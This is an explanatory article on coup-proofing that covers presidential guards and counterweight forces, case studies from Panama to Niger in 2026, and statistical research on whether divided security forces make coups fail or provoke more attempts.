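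Major Moisés Giroldi had the task of putting down a coup attempt against Panama's military ruler, General Manuel Noriega, in March 1988, according to UCDP's *Military faction (forces of Moisés Giroldi)*. On 3 October 1989 he led one himself. He planned to seize the military headquarters, unite the units that opposed Noriega and force the general to resign. He foresaw that other units would come to Noriega's rescue and asked American forces to block them, according to UCDP's *Panama*. The United States offered asylum to the plotters' families but sent no combat troops.

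The rebels took the headquarters and made Noriega and his staff give up their posts for a few hours. Loyal units fought back, among them the Macho de Monte, a commando company based at Río Hato. The coup collapsed after about six hours of heavy fighting, and Noriega's men executed Giroldi and nine others.

Panama is the clearest example of how resistance can defeat a coup, because the rebels had already captured the ruler. But the Macho de Monte belonged to the same Defense Forces as the rebels, so it was closer to a favoured army unit than to a counterweight with its own chain of command.

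Noriega's escape was also unusual. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, studied coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that they were more likely to succeed when plotters captured the leader. Capture was less likely where the regime had already created a presidential guard as a counterweight. In the decision rule, capturing the ruler lowers *p* for every unit, so a guard that prevents capture also makes other units more willing to resist.

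### Expectations and firepower

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing power* puts much less weight on fighting. It draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a list of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh sees coups as coordination games, like the earlier example of the three garrisons. He rejects the idea that they are battles, which the stronger side wins, or violent elections, in which officers back the side they prefer.

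*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) recounts Singh's interviews with many officers in Ghana. Most told him that their politics had little to do with the side they took, and that they wanted to be on the winning side. Plotters should therefore use their first broadcast to convince other officers that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact". During the Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters had far more troops than Boris Yeltsin, who led the opposition. Yeltsin's camp spread the belief that soldiers were deserting the plotters, who then called off their attack on parliament.

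Singh and De Bruin disagree about one thing. Singh's model assumes that both factions in the army care more about avoiding bloodshed among soldiers than about their own interests, as Sutton (2016) notes in a review of *Seizing Power*. That may be true of officers who would keep their jobs under either government, but is unlikely for guardsmen who expect the plotters to disband them.

The two accounts are otherwise compatible. Singh explains how commanders arrive at *p*, and De Bruin explains why a guard will fight when *p* is too low for an army unit. Even a guard will stop fighting if *p* falls far enough, so a convincing broadcast can also persuade guardsmen to give up.

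By fighting, a guard can also change what other commanders believe. Suppose the commander of a garrison hears the rebels' broadcast and gives the coup a 70% chance of success. Three hours later, the guard is still holding the palace. Assume that guards hold out this long in 20% of coups that succeed and 60% of those that fail. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the coup a new chance of

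(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.44.

The guard has gained no ground, but the commander now thinks the coup will probably fail. This helps the ruler even if the garrison only stays in barracks, because the rebels lose reinforcements they were counting on. A few hundred guards can therefore defeat a coup even if they could not beat the whole army, as long as other commanders know the guards are still fighting.

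In Kenya the rebels held the only broadcasting station for about three hours. Recapturing it took only a small battle, but according to Horsby the broadcast that followed helped end the "bandwagon effect" and so contributed to the coup's collapse.

Orbach accepts much of Singh's theory but thinks it neglects ideology. In February 1936 junior officers seized much of central Tokyo, and some generals sympathised with them. The emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt and told his generals that if they did not, he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. The generals turned on the rebels. Orbach attributes this more to the emperor's divine status, which made his orders impossible to resist, than to the troops he threatened to lead.

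He also thinks Singh's emphasis on broadcasts is a little dated. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels captured a major television station and announced that they had taken power, but President Erdoğan was still free and addressed the country through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks, and the opposition parties denounced the coup. A guard that gets the ruler to safety with a working phone may now do more to defeat a coup than one that holds the television station.

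## Palace attacks beaten off by guards in Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Congo and Niger

Between 2011 and 2026, armed men attacked seats of power in Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Niger, and loyal forces defeated them. Most of the groups were small and could hardly have won without help from inside. The group that attacked in Niger in August 2026 was far stronger. The presidential guard kept it out of the palace but needed Russian help to retake the capital's air base.

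### Gambia, 30 December 2014

Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled Gambia since his 1994 coup, was abroad when Lamin Sanneh attacked State House, the presidential residence in Banjul. Sanneh, a lieutenant colonel, had once commanded the guard there. He had about a dozen men at most, including Gambian emigrants who had served in the American armed forces.

According to US prosecutors, who later charged survivors, the plotters expected the guards to give up rather than die for Jammeh. They also hoped other Gambian soldiers would join them. One team fired into the air at the front entrance, and the guards shot back from their towers. The attack had collapsed by morning, and Sanneh and at least two of his men were dead. Jammeh flew home, had relatives of the attackers arrested, and tried soldiers before a secret court martial, which sentenced three to death.

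Sanneh knew the building and many of the guards, which probably made him too confident. The guards could see how few men he had brought, so they had little reason to join him.

### Guinea-Bissau, 2022 and 2023

On 1 February 2022 gunmen attacked the government palace in Bissau while President Umaro Sissoco Embaló was holding a cabinet meeting. It is unclear how many gunmen there were or what they expected the men protecting the building to do. Loyal forces defeated them after about five hours of shooting, and the government said 11 people had died. Embaló said the army as a whole had not taken part and blamed drug traffickers. West African states sent several hundred soldiers to help stabilise the country, and Embaló dissolved parliament in May.

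The clash of December 2023 in Guinea-Bissau began with a corruption case. On the night of 30 November, members of the National Guard, a force under the interior ministry, removed the finance minister and the treasury secretary from police custody and withdrew to a barracks. Presidential guards attacked them, which they may not have expected. By the next day at least two people had died and the National Guard's commander, Colonel Victor Tchongo, was a prisoner.

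Embaló, who was at a climate summit in Dubai, came home, called the episode an attempted coup and dissolved the parliament, which his opponents controlled. But Tchongo's men had not attacked the palace and may only have wanted to free the two officials. Both forces were separate from the army, so a ruler who builds several counterweights to the army may need one to fight another.

### Kinshasa, 2011 and 2024

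About 60 men tried to break into President Joseph Kabila's residence in Kinshasa on 27 February 2011. The Republican Guard that protected him had more than 10,000 soldiers, answered to him instead of the army, and received regular pay. Some of the attackers reportedly had military training. There was a rumour that they were discontented guardsmen, which would explain why so few attacked so large a force, but the information minister denied it.

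In Congo, President Kabila's guards drove off the attackers the same day, although fighting spread to a nearby army base. The authorities arrested about 30 people. Officials first reported six or seven attackers dead, but later counts were higher. Kabila called it a coup attempt and kept the guard as his main protection.

Before dawn on 19 May 2024, Christian Malanga, a Congolese opposition figure who lived in the United States, led a group of about 50, by the army's count, in an attack on the home of Vital Kamerhe, a leading politician. They then entered the Palais de la Nation, where President Félix Tshisekedi has his offices but does not live. Malanga broadcast live from the grounds and told the president to leave. He had no known support in the army, and people in Kinshasa speculated that somebody inside had promised him help or lured him in.

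The Republican Guard and other forces ended the attack within about three hours. Malanga, several other attackers and two police officers at Kamerhe's house died. A military court later sentenced 37 people to death, including three Americans. Tshisekedi commuted the Americans' sentences in 2025.

### Niamey, 29 August 2026

Niger's presidential guard defeated a coup attempt in March 2021 but overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023, according to ADF's *Niger coup underscores dangers of presidential guards* (2023). General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who had commanded the guard in Niamey since 2011, led the 2023 coup and became Niger's ruler.

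The men who attacked in 2026 were mostly army special forces, according to RFI's *Niger* (2026). Some had come to the capital from the regions of Tillabéri and Dosso, where they were fighting jihadist groups. The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) cites state media reports of hundreds of disaffected soldiers. Nobody has published a reliable count or established which unit attacked which site.

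The attackers in Niger seem to have expected more help from the rest of the army than from the guard. RFI reports that they hoped other units would join them, but none did. Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger* (2026) adds that loyal forces stopped some reinforcements on the road and that other reinforcements set out too late.

Shooting began around midnight on the Friday or soon after. According to Janes' *Attempted coup in Niger very likely expands division between army and government* (2026), the fighting started at the palace and the television station, and the presidential guard then drove the attackers back to Air Base 101, next to the international airport. RFI instead reports that the attackers seized the base during the night and held it while they failed elsewhere. In both accounts, the guard kept them out of the palace.

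The television station was less secure. In an interview carried by allAfrica's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026), Yvan Guichaoua, a researcher at the Bonn International Centre for Conflict Studies, was unsure whether presidential guards were protecting the building. People more often mentioned the Republican Guard, a separate force in Niger, and for much of the day nobody knew which side it would take. The state channel went off the air for just over an hour on Saturday morning, according to Ehigiator's *Niger Junta Regains Control As Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace* (2026).

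The attackers never broadcast a claim to have taken power, so in Singh's terms they failed to "make a fact". But commanders elsewhere did not rush to help Tchiani either. Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup* says that some units hesitated and that one battalion reportedly refused to assault the air base.

That left the guard to attack an airfield held by experienced troops. Wassim Nasr of the Soufan Center, a New York research group, said that the mutineers outnumbered the guardsmen sent to retake the base, and that it was unclear who was in control until the Russians stepped in (Asadu, 2026, *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta*).

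The Russians belonged to the Africa Corps, a force under Russia's defence ministry that has taken over much of Wagner's work in Africa. It had an estimated 200 to 300 people in Niger, with headquarters at the airport. After Niger asked for help, it supported the guard on the ground and from the air. According to the Egmont Institute, exploding drones hit the remaining mutineers hard and hastened their surrender. They surrendered on Saturday evening, most of a day after the first shots.

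The government published no death toll in the first days. Asadu reports that dozens of soldiers were dead or under arrest, and a diplomatic source quoted by Ehigiator said only that several rebels had died.

### Two armies

Moussa Traoure writes in allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) that Niger in effect has two armies, the presidential guard and everyone else. Since the 2023 coup the guard has received the best equipment and the safest and most comfortable postings. Regular units in the south-west have been losing men to the Islamic State and to JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate.

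Janes' casualty figures support the second half of this account. Janes recorded 1,266 deaths in the security forces between the 2023 coup and July 2026, or about 33 a month, compared with an average of nine a month in the three years before 2023. At least 18 soldiers reportedly died in one attack in Dosso about a week before the mutiny.

Late payment, poor food and a lack of ammunition may have angered Niger's soldiers more than the size of their salaries. Most soldiers earn less than €150 (about $170) a month, and many support six or more relatives on it, the Sahel specialist Abdoulaye Sounaye says in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Exposes Cracks in the Military* (2026). But €150 is more than the country's median wage, which Janes puts at roughly $132, using figures from 2022.

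The attack in Niamey followed repeated warning signs. In May 2025 soldiers near Termit, in the east, took their officers captive over equipment, food and late pay. The next month troops at Téra and Filingué refused to go on missions. The Téra garrison demanded "plenty of ammunition", among other things, and Janes lists Téra among the bases whose troops joined the attack. In July 2026 another unit refused to leave the capital for the front.

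The guard's privileges may not have caused the revolt, because soldiers who are losing a war may rebel anyway. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), Salah Ben Hammou, who studies coups, puts more weight on the war. He argues that junior officers bear its burdens and have little say in how the junta fights it. The two explanations are compatible, since a soldier short of ammunition has more cause for anger if he knows the best equipment is at the palace.

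Tchiani's response did little about either complaint. On 11 September he replaced the chief of staff, General Moussa Salaou Barmou, with Mamane Sani Kiaou. A junior officer had confronted Barmou in 2025 over how the war was being run and the shortage of resources, so the change may have been partly meant to please the troops. But Traoure points out that a new high command does not give soldiers the ammunition and reinforcements they lack. The authorities also arrested a former defence minister, Kalla Moutari, and many soldiers.

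### Mutiny or coup attempt?

The defence minister's first statement called the violence a "mood movement", from a French expression for an outburst of discontent. The ruling council later called it a coup attempt, according to The Sahel Brief's *Sahel Morning Brief* (2026). The government also accused France of organising it. France denied this, and the Al Jazeera Centre for Studies found no independently verifiable public evidence for the accusation.

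Guichaoua leans towards calling it a coup attempt, because the palace, the television station and the airport have been the classic targets of coups for decades. Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) accepts that armed mutineers targeted strategic sites but finds the public evidence too thin to reconstruct an organised plan to take power. The Egmont Institute suggests that the rebels may have changed their aims during the day.

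Powell and Thyne list it as a coup attempt, which seems reasonable because an armed assault on the presidential palace is hard to read as a protest over rations. But nobody knows whom the attackers wanted to put in Tchiani's place. If they had no candidate, that might help explain why other units held back.

### Foreign troops as protectors

Pape Ibrahima Kane, a Senegalese governance expert, told Deutsche Welle that without the Russians' help, Niger would have had a new government. DW judged that Russia's Africa Corps was probably decisive in ending the revolt quickly, but that the guard and other loyal forces also contributed substantially.

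The guard had already saved the palace, so Tchiani was not about to fall on Saturday afternoon, but delay was dangerous. In 2023 the plotters took roughly 24 hours to win over senior commanders while they held Bazoum prisoner. If the rebels of 2026 had still held the air base on Sunday, units that were waiting might have begun to think the rebels would win.

Foreign troops also have different reasons to fight, since they have no old classmates among the mutineers and no career in the national army to protect. Nasr thinks full repression is easier for a foreign force. The Russians' prospects after a coup (*J* in the decision rule for when a unit resists) may also have been poor, because new rulers might have expelled them as Tchiani's junta had expelled the French.

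But a foreign contingent fights only if its own government wants it to. Italy had a few hundred soldiers at the same airport, and they helped neither side. In July 2023 France and the United States each had more than 1,000 troops in Niger, and none of them freed Bazoum. A ruler who survives with foreign help also owes something for it, and the Egmont Institute expects Tchiani to find it hard to refuse Russia a bigger role.

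Algeria's part is less clear. On 30 August four of its Su-30 fighters landed at Niamey with a tanker aircraft. Algeria had never before announced a deployment of combat aircraft to a neighbouring country, according to Binnie's *Algeria deploys fighter jets to Niamey*. President Abdelmadjid Tebboune said in October that he had sent the planes to help thwart a coup attempt (Grenada Chronicle, *Algeria sent fighter jets to Niger to thwart ‘coup attempt’, president says*, 2026). Traoure cites the American researcher Alex Thurston for the claim that the Algerian air force supported the loyalists.

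The Algerian jets probably played no combat role, since they arrived on Sunday and the mutineers had surrendered on Saturday evening. The Vatican's news agency Fides, in allAfrica's *Algeria Sends Fighter Jets to Niger After a Failed Military Coup* (2026), wrote that the Algerians did not appear to have helped suppress the revolt. Unless there were earlier, undocumented flights, the jets could at most have discouraged a second attempt.

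Benin is a closer parallel to the Russian intervention because, as in Niamey, the guard saved the president and foreigners helped defeat rebels who had fallen back to a base. On 7 December 2025, soldiers led by Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri attacked President Patrice Talon's residence in Cotonou and announced on state television that they had removed him. The Republican Guard held the residence, but the mutineers still had armoured vehicles. Nigeria sent aircraft and troops against them at Benin's request, and French special forces helped with the final clearing operations.

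Guards defending their own building have walls and prepared positions, and their attackers must cross open ground. The rebels gain these advantages when the fighting moves to their base. Quinlivan argued that a parallel force only needs to be able to fight around critical points, but these two cases suggest that a ruler may also need someone who can recapture a base before other garrisons change their minds.

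### What the attackers were counting on

Sanneh is the clearest case of an attacker who counted on help from the guards, and Malanga may have done so too. In Niger the attackers hoped for support from other army units. For Kinshasa in 2011 and Bissau in 2022, there is no good evidence either way. Still, 60 men do not usually attack a force of 10,000 unless they expect some of it to stand aside or the president to be poorly protected.

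Defeating such small groups is weak evidence that a guard could stop the regular army, because almost any alert force with machine guns can beat a dozen men at a gate. The guard in Niamey faced the hardest test among these cases and passed only half of it without help.

Attackers with allies close to the president may not need to storm the palace. On 26 November 2025, the day before Guinea-Bissau's electoral commission was due to announce presidential election results, officers declared that they had taken power. There was some shooting near the palace and the commission, but no battle like those of 2022 and 2023. Brigadier General Denis N'Canha, the head of President Embaló's military office, read the announcement. The next day General Horta N'Tam, the head of the army and reportedly an ally of Embaló, took the oath as transitional leader. He chose General Tomás Djassi, who had reportedly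 served on Embaló's personal staff, to command the armed forces.

Less than two years before the 2025 coup in Guinea-Bissau, presidential guards had fought the National Guard on Embaló's behalf while he was abroad. In 2025, men who ran his security sided against him, and nobody seriously resisted. The commitment problem no longer applied, because guardsmen had little reason to fear new rulers who were already their superiors.

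### Staged and inflated attempts

Another possible explanation for the quiet in Bissau is that Embaló arranged his own removal to avoid an election defeat. Former Nigerian president Goodluck Jonathan, who was in Bissau as an election observer, and Senegal's prime minister, Ousmane Sonko, both suspected this. Jonathan called the takeover a "ceremonial coup", and Sonko called it a sham. Embaló had telephoned French media himself to say he had been deposed, and he soon left the country unharmed. The electoral commission later said it could not publish the results because armed men had taken the tally sheets.

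No public evidence settles whether Embaló arranged the coup, and the officers may equally have used the disputed election for their own ends. If he did arrange it, his guards did not fail him, and the coup is not evidence of whether plotters can win over a guard. That possibility makes the coup weaker evidence than it first seems.

Governments have more often had reason to invent or exaggerate a failed coup attempt than to play one down. Embaló dissolved parliament after the events of both 2022 and 2023, and his opponents accused him of using the second as a pretext. People died in the fighting in December 2023, but that does not prove it was a coup attempt. Similarly, armed men certainly attacked the residence in Kinshasa in 2011, but it was Kabila who called the attack a coup attempt. In Niger, the government at first had reason to play down the attack, and the defence ministry did so.

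Staged coup attempts can also distort statistics, because rulers who stage them usually make sure they fail. If a country with a strong guard has 20 real attempts, of which 10 fail, and its rulers stage five more that also fail, researchers who count all 25 as real will put the failure rate at 60% instead of 50%. This makes the guard look more effective than it is and coup attempts look more common.

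## Statistical evidence on whether coups fail more often against divided forces

Most studies that compare failure rates across many coup attempts, against rulers with and without counterweights, find that coups fail more often against divided forces. But the estimates are imprecise and depend on how researchers measure the division. Such comparisons are needed because about half of all coup attempts fail, so individual cases in which guards defeated a coup cannot show that guards make failure more likely.

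### Measuring by head count

Most early studies took their figures from *The Military Balance*, a yearly survey of the world's armed forces by the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt used it to list each country's organisations that could fight on land. They left out bodies that could not oppose a coup, such as port authorities and maritime police, and then calculated an effective number of forces:

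effective number = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

Each *s* is one force's share of all personnel. A country with a single army scores 1, and a country with two equal forces scores 2.

Suppose a country has an army of 100,000, a presidential guard of 30,000 and a gendarmerie of 20,000. Their shares are 0.667, 0.2 and 0.133, so the effective number is

1 / (0.444 + 0.040 + 0.018) ≈ 1.99.

The country has three forces but scores almost the same as a country with two armies of 75,000 each. A coup would probably go differently in the two countries, because the first country's army is twice as large as its other two forces combined.

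Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, also used a simpler measure, the paramilitary share of all personnel, which is one third in this example. He wanted to distinguish countries like Togo and Kenya, each of which had one paramilitary force able to fight on land. Togo's gendarmerie had 750 members and faced an army more than ten times as large, while Kenya's General Service Unit was a quarter of the size of the army. A count of organisations is the same for both countries, but the effective number is at most 1.2 for Togo and about 1.5 for Kenya.

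All these measures are affected by gaps in *The Military Balance*. Its early editions covered only states with at least 5,000 soldiers and omitted many African countries, although Africa had more coup attempts than any other region. Powell filled some of the gaps from the institute's other publications. An older dataset by Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer, which combines the number of forces with their size, covers only 1966 to 1986. According to Powell, 75% of its values are estimates interpolated from neighbouring years.

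### Measuring by command and location

De Bruin's State Security Forces dataset covers 375 forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010, and records who commands each force, how it is equipped and where it is based. De Bruin's location criterion requires a force to be based within 60 miles (about 100 kilometres) of the capital, as Jin (2024) explains in *Coup-proofing: latent concept and measurement*.

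The two approaches can give very different results for a country like India, whose large Border Security Force is too far from the capital to be a counterweight. If India had only an army of 1.2 million and a border force of 250,000, its effective number of forces would be 1.4 and its number of counterweights would be zero.

If a ruler with an army of 100,000 adds a palace guard of 1,000, the effective number of forces rises only from 1 to 1.02, but the number of counterweights rises from zero to one. De Bruin's approach of counting counterweights is better suited to the early hours of a coup, when a thousand soldiers at the palace can matter more than a division on the border.

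### Powell's estimates

Powell studied 151 states from 1962 to 2008. His model first estimates the chance that a country has a coup attempt in a given year, and then the chance that the attempt succeeds. The second stage corrects for the fact that countries with coup attempts are not a random sample.

He ran the model separately with three measures of divided forces. The table gives his results for coup success, with 95% intervals calculated from his standard errors. A negative coefficient means that coups succeeded less often where the forces were more divided.

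| Measure | Years the measure covers | Coefficient (standard error) | 95% interval | Country-years with an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paramilitary share | 1964–2008 | −0.096 (0.054) | −0.202 to 0.010 | 231 |
| Effective number | 1970–1999 | −0.311 (0.167) | −0.638 to 0.016 | 141 |
| Belkin and Schofer's measure | 1966–1986 | −0.175 (0.107) | −0.385 to 0.035 | 83 |

All three coefficients are negative, but all three intervals include zero. Powell reports the results as significant at the 10% level, which is weaker than the usual 5% standard. When he left military spending per soldier out of the model, the coefficient for the effective number became −0.348 (standard error 0.154), and its interval excludes zero. The three measures draw on much the same source and many of the same coups, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies would be.

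The effects look larger in Powell's predicted success rates. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile on Belkin and Schofer's measure lowers a coup's predicted chance of success from 69% to 36%. He reports that the same move cuts it by 31% for the paramilitary share and from 77% to 22% for the effective number.

That last fall is hard to square with the coefficient. Powell's text describes a probit model, but the notes to his tables describe logistic regressions. In a logistic regression, a coefficient of −0.311 means that each additional effective force multiplies the odds of success by e^−0.311, or about 0.73. Suppose a country has only an army and a coup there has an even chance. If the ruler adds the guard and gendarmerie from the earlier example, the effective number rises by 0.99. The odds of success fall from 1 to

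e^(−0.311 × 0.99) ≈ 0.735,

and the chance of success falls to 0.735 / 1.735, or about 42%. The ends of the 95% interval give 35% and 50%. A fall from 77% to 22% would take about eight additional effective forces, or about five if the model is a probit. Hardly any state has that many forces of similar size.

A fall in the success rate of coup attempts from 50% to 42% modestly reduces a ruler's risk of losing power. If there is a 4% chance of an attempt each year, and the new forces do not change that chance, the ruler's yearly risk of being removed by a coup falls from 2% to 1.7%. Over 20 years, the risk falls from about 33% to 29%.

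Powell's article *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* uses a similar model with data from 1961 to 2000 and concludes that counterbalancing is effective. But according to Jin, Powell's published results linked only paramilitary forces to lower coup success rates, and the effective number had no significant effect. The finding for the effective number therefore seems to depend on details of the sample and the model.

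### De Bruin's results and later tests

De Bruin found in 2018 that counterbalancing makes coup attempts more likely to fail, and her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) reports the same finding. Both rest on her own data on security forces. This is better evidence than the head counts because the data cover forces that could plausibly reach a coup in time.

Differences in army strength are unlikely to explain the pattern. For them to create a false link between counterweights and failed coups, rulers with weak armies would have to build more counterweights, and weak armies would have to fail more often at coups. De Bruin found only weak correlations between military strength and coup success, and between military strength and counterbalancing, according to The Strategy Bridge's review of her book. Her check does not cover other differences between countries, such as the skill of the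 ruler.

Most of these models assume that each additional force has a similar effect. In *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) tested whether division protects rulers until a country has about two equally strong military organisations and endangers them beyond that point. They expected this pattern for both the number of coup attempts and whether attempts succeeded, but their data for 1975 to 1999 supported it only for the number of attempts. The pattern could still exist for outcomes, because 25 years may include too few attempts to reveal it.

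Jin's study is more recent but provides less evidence about what happens once a coup has begun. It combines 16 signs of coup-proofing into one index for 76 countries between 1965 and 2005. The signs include counterweights, military purges, civilian ministers and cuts in defence spending. The index runs from about −1.8 to 1.9, and a rise of one point lowers the odds of a successful coup in a given year by about 36% (the coefficient is −0.44, with a standard error of 0.22).

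But Jin's coefficient for coup attempts is almost the same, at −0.43. If attempts and successes fall at the same rate, the share of attempts that succeed does not change. The effect on successful coups is also no longer statistically significant once Jin controls for democracy and income. These results therefore give little support to the idea that coups fail more often against divided forces, but they do not refute it. Purges and budget cuts may work differently from counterweights, and the index cannot separate them.

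In his review of De Bruin's book, Gutmann writes that his own research has left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing's ability to prevent coups. He cites *When to Expect a Coup D’État* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt 2016), which uses extreme bounds analysis. This method repeats a regression with different sets of explanatory factors to find out which results survive. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* says the analysis covered 66 factors and three million models.

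Gutmann considers his view consistent with De Bruin's, since she also found that counterbalancing does not reduce the number of coup attempts. A guard that fails to deter plotters may still defeat them. But Gutmann wants to know how her results for coup success change with different measures of counterbalancing. Powell's comparison is only a partial answer, because all three of his measures rely on head counts.

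### Rulers who expect trouble

Rulers choose when to build counterweights. If they do so mainly when officers are already plotting, counterweights will be most common where coups are most dangerous. The statistics would then understate how much protection counterweights give.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Jin notes that some researchers think rulers coup-proof when the risk of a coup is rising, while others think they wait until the risk is low. A secure ruler can risk offending the army. If secure rulers build most of the guards, coups against them may fail because the rulers were already strong.

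*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how a failed coup can affect whether a ruler builds a counterweight. Suppose a president defeats a coup, jails the ablest officers and then creates a guard. If the next coup also fails, the guard may get credit for what the arrests achieved. De Bruin acknowledges a similar difficulty in her work on coup attempts, where she cannot tell from the data whether counterweights provoke attempts or rulers build counterweights because they expect attempts.

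One remedy is to compare each country with itself at different times. This removes lasting differences between countries, which matter because Jin found the most coup-proofing in monarchies and the least in military regimes. Jin's coefficient for successful coups barely changes here, at −0.41 with a standard error of 0.23. But the comparison drops countries that had no successful coups, which reduces the sample from 2,947 country-years to 1,708. It also cannot separate the effect of a new guard from that of a purge in the same year.

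### Plotters who choose their moment

Researchers can observe outcomes only for attempted coups. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that plotters must be highly selective, because coups are rare yet about half succeed. If so, the success rate may hide much of a guard's effect.

Suppose 100 groups of officers are considering a coup against rulers without guards. Half have a 70% chance of success and half have a 40% chance. If each group requires at least a 40% chance to go ahead, all of them do, and 55% succeed. If every ruler instead has a guard that lowers each group's chance by 20 percentage points, the stronger groups still go ahead with a 50% chance, but the weaker groups, with only a 20% chance, do not. The observed success rate therefore falls by only five points, from 55% to 50%, even though the guard lowers every group's chance by 20.

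In this example the guards also halve the number of attempts. De Bruin found no such reduction, which suggests that this kind of selection does not hide much of the effect. But officers may also attack in anger or haste because a new guard threatens their position. If their coups fail because of poor planning, the guard will look more effective than it is.

Plotters may also be worse judges of their chances than this argument assumes. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* lists 13 attempts in Venezuela, all of which failed, and 13 in Haiti, nine of which succeeded. If Venezuelan plotters had had an even chance each time, the probability of 13 failures in a row would have been about one in 8,000, so they either misjudged their chances or accepted poor ones.

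Powell's two-stage model is meant to correct for selection. It works best if some factor affects whether officers attempt a coup but does not directly affect whether they succeed. His model for the paramilitary share uses the same factors at both stages, so the correction depends heavily on assumptions about how everything the model leaves out is distributed. His model for the effective number includes the years since the last coup only at the first stage. That helps if recent coups encourage new attempts without making them easier to carry out, which is doubtful because officers who have just taken part in a coup know how to organise another.

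### Loyalty on paper

Neither the effective number nor De Bruin's dataset can be used to predict whether a guard will fight. A dataset would list the Dominican police of 1965 as a counterweight, even though some of them joined the rebels.

If unreliable guards are scattered at random among the rest, they make counterweights look less useful than loyal ones are. Suppose a loyal guard lowers the success rate from 50% to 30%, and an unreliable one makes no difference. If a third of all guards are unreliable, the average success rate against rulers with guards is

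(2/3 × 30%) + (1/3 × 50%) ≈ 37%.

The measured effect is then 13 points instead of 20. This is the usual reply to the objection about loyalty, and it favours De Bruin's conclusion. But loyal guards may be most common under popular or wealthy rulers, who would survive more coups anyway. If so, some of the guard's apparent effect is due to the ruler's popularity or wealth.

The average of 37% is also the more relevant figure for a ruler deciding whether to build a guard, because nobody can be certain beforehand which guards will be loyal.

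Newer datasets may help researchers measure loyalty more directly. *The Security-Force Ethnicity (SFE) Project* records how far ethnic groups took part in the officer corps and the ranks of Middle Eastern militaries between 1946 and 2013. Shared ethnicity is an imperfect guide to loyalty, since rulers' own relatives have led coups. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) examines disloyalty itself. However, it covers campaigns against governments, and soldiers who refuse to shoot at a crowd might still fight other soldiers during a coup.

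### The years since 2010

De Bruin's data end in 2010, Powell's in 2008 and Jin's in 2005, so none covers the wave of African coups that began around 2020. The coup lists seem to have gained 34 attempts between 2010 and 2024. Of these, 18 (53%) succeeded, a rate close to the earlier average.

So few new cases could hardly reverse a result based on the earlier decades. Suppose half of the 457 attempts up to 2010 were against rulers with counterweights, and 42% of those succeeded (96 of 228). Even if 17 of the later attempts were against such rulers and all succeeded, the rate would rise only to 46% (113 of 245). But an average over sixty years could hide a recent decline in how well guards defeat coups.

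Researchers who extend the data will also have to decide how to treat the 2023 coup in Niger, in which the presidential guard overthrew the president. If they count it as a successful coup against a ruler with a counterweight, guards will look less effective at stopping other soldiers, but if they exclude it, the estimates will omit one of the main risks of having a guard.

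## Do counterweights deter coup attempts or provoke them?

A counterweight that makes coups fail more often can still leave a ruler less safe if officers respond by attempting more of them. It could also deter attempts, since officers who expect to lose have little reason to try. De Bruin finds no sign of deterrence in her data, and finds more attempts in the year after a ruler creates a new force. Some other researchers find fewer attempts, although several of them measured something broader than counterweights.

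### Why officers might hold back or hurry

In *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, Powell expected counterweights to deter coup attempts because soldiers find it harder to organise a plot when they must coordinate across several forces. Some plotters would give up while trying to organise, and others would be deterred by the palace guard because they thought they would probably be imprisoned or executed.

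A new force can also provoke a coup. Officers may strike before it has the recruits and weapons to stop them, or because they resent it for taking money, equipment and standing from the army. Many soldiers in Niger seem to have felt this resentment before the attack of August 2026.

An invented example shows how the same presidential guard can both provoke and deter coup attempts. Suppose a group of officers values taking power at 10, a failed coup at −12 and their present position at 0. If a coup has an even chance of success, its expected value to them is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1, so they don't attempt one.

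The ruler then announces a guard that will be ready in a year. Once it is ready, the army will lose influence and part of its budget, which lowers the officers' position to −4, and a coup will have only a 30% chance of success. A coup would then be worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 12 = −5.4, which is worse than −4, so the officers would put up with the guard. But a coup today is still worth −1, which is better than −4, so they attack while the guard is being trained.

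If the finished guard would instead lower the officers' position to −6, they would prefer a coup even after the guard was ready. So whether a guard ever deters them depends on both how much it takes from the army and how well it can fight.

### The year after a new force appears

De Bruin compared coup attempts with her data on security forces, compiled from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources. She found that rulers with counterweights did not face fewer attempts. New counterweights were associated with a statistically significant increase in attempts the following year, according to The Strategy Bridge.

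Pre-emption and fresh resentment would both produce a rise in coup attempts in the first year. But if fully formed guards deterred officers, as in the example above, rulers with long-established counterweights should face fewer attempts than rulers with none. De Bruin found no such difference, possibly because resentment persists and cancels out the deterrence.

New popular militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the next year, while new presidential guards and militarised police forces had no statistically significant effect. Officers may resent a militia more because it is large and visible and they see it as a sign that the ruler would rather trust armed party members. An intelligence service threatens plotters directly, so they may act before informers find them. A police force has ordinary duties and looks less like a second army.

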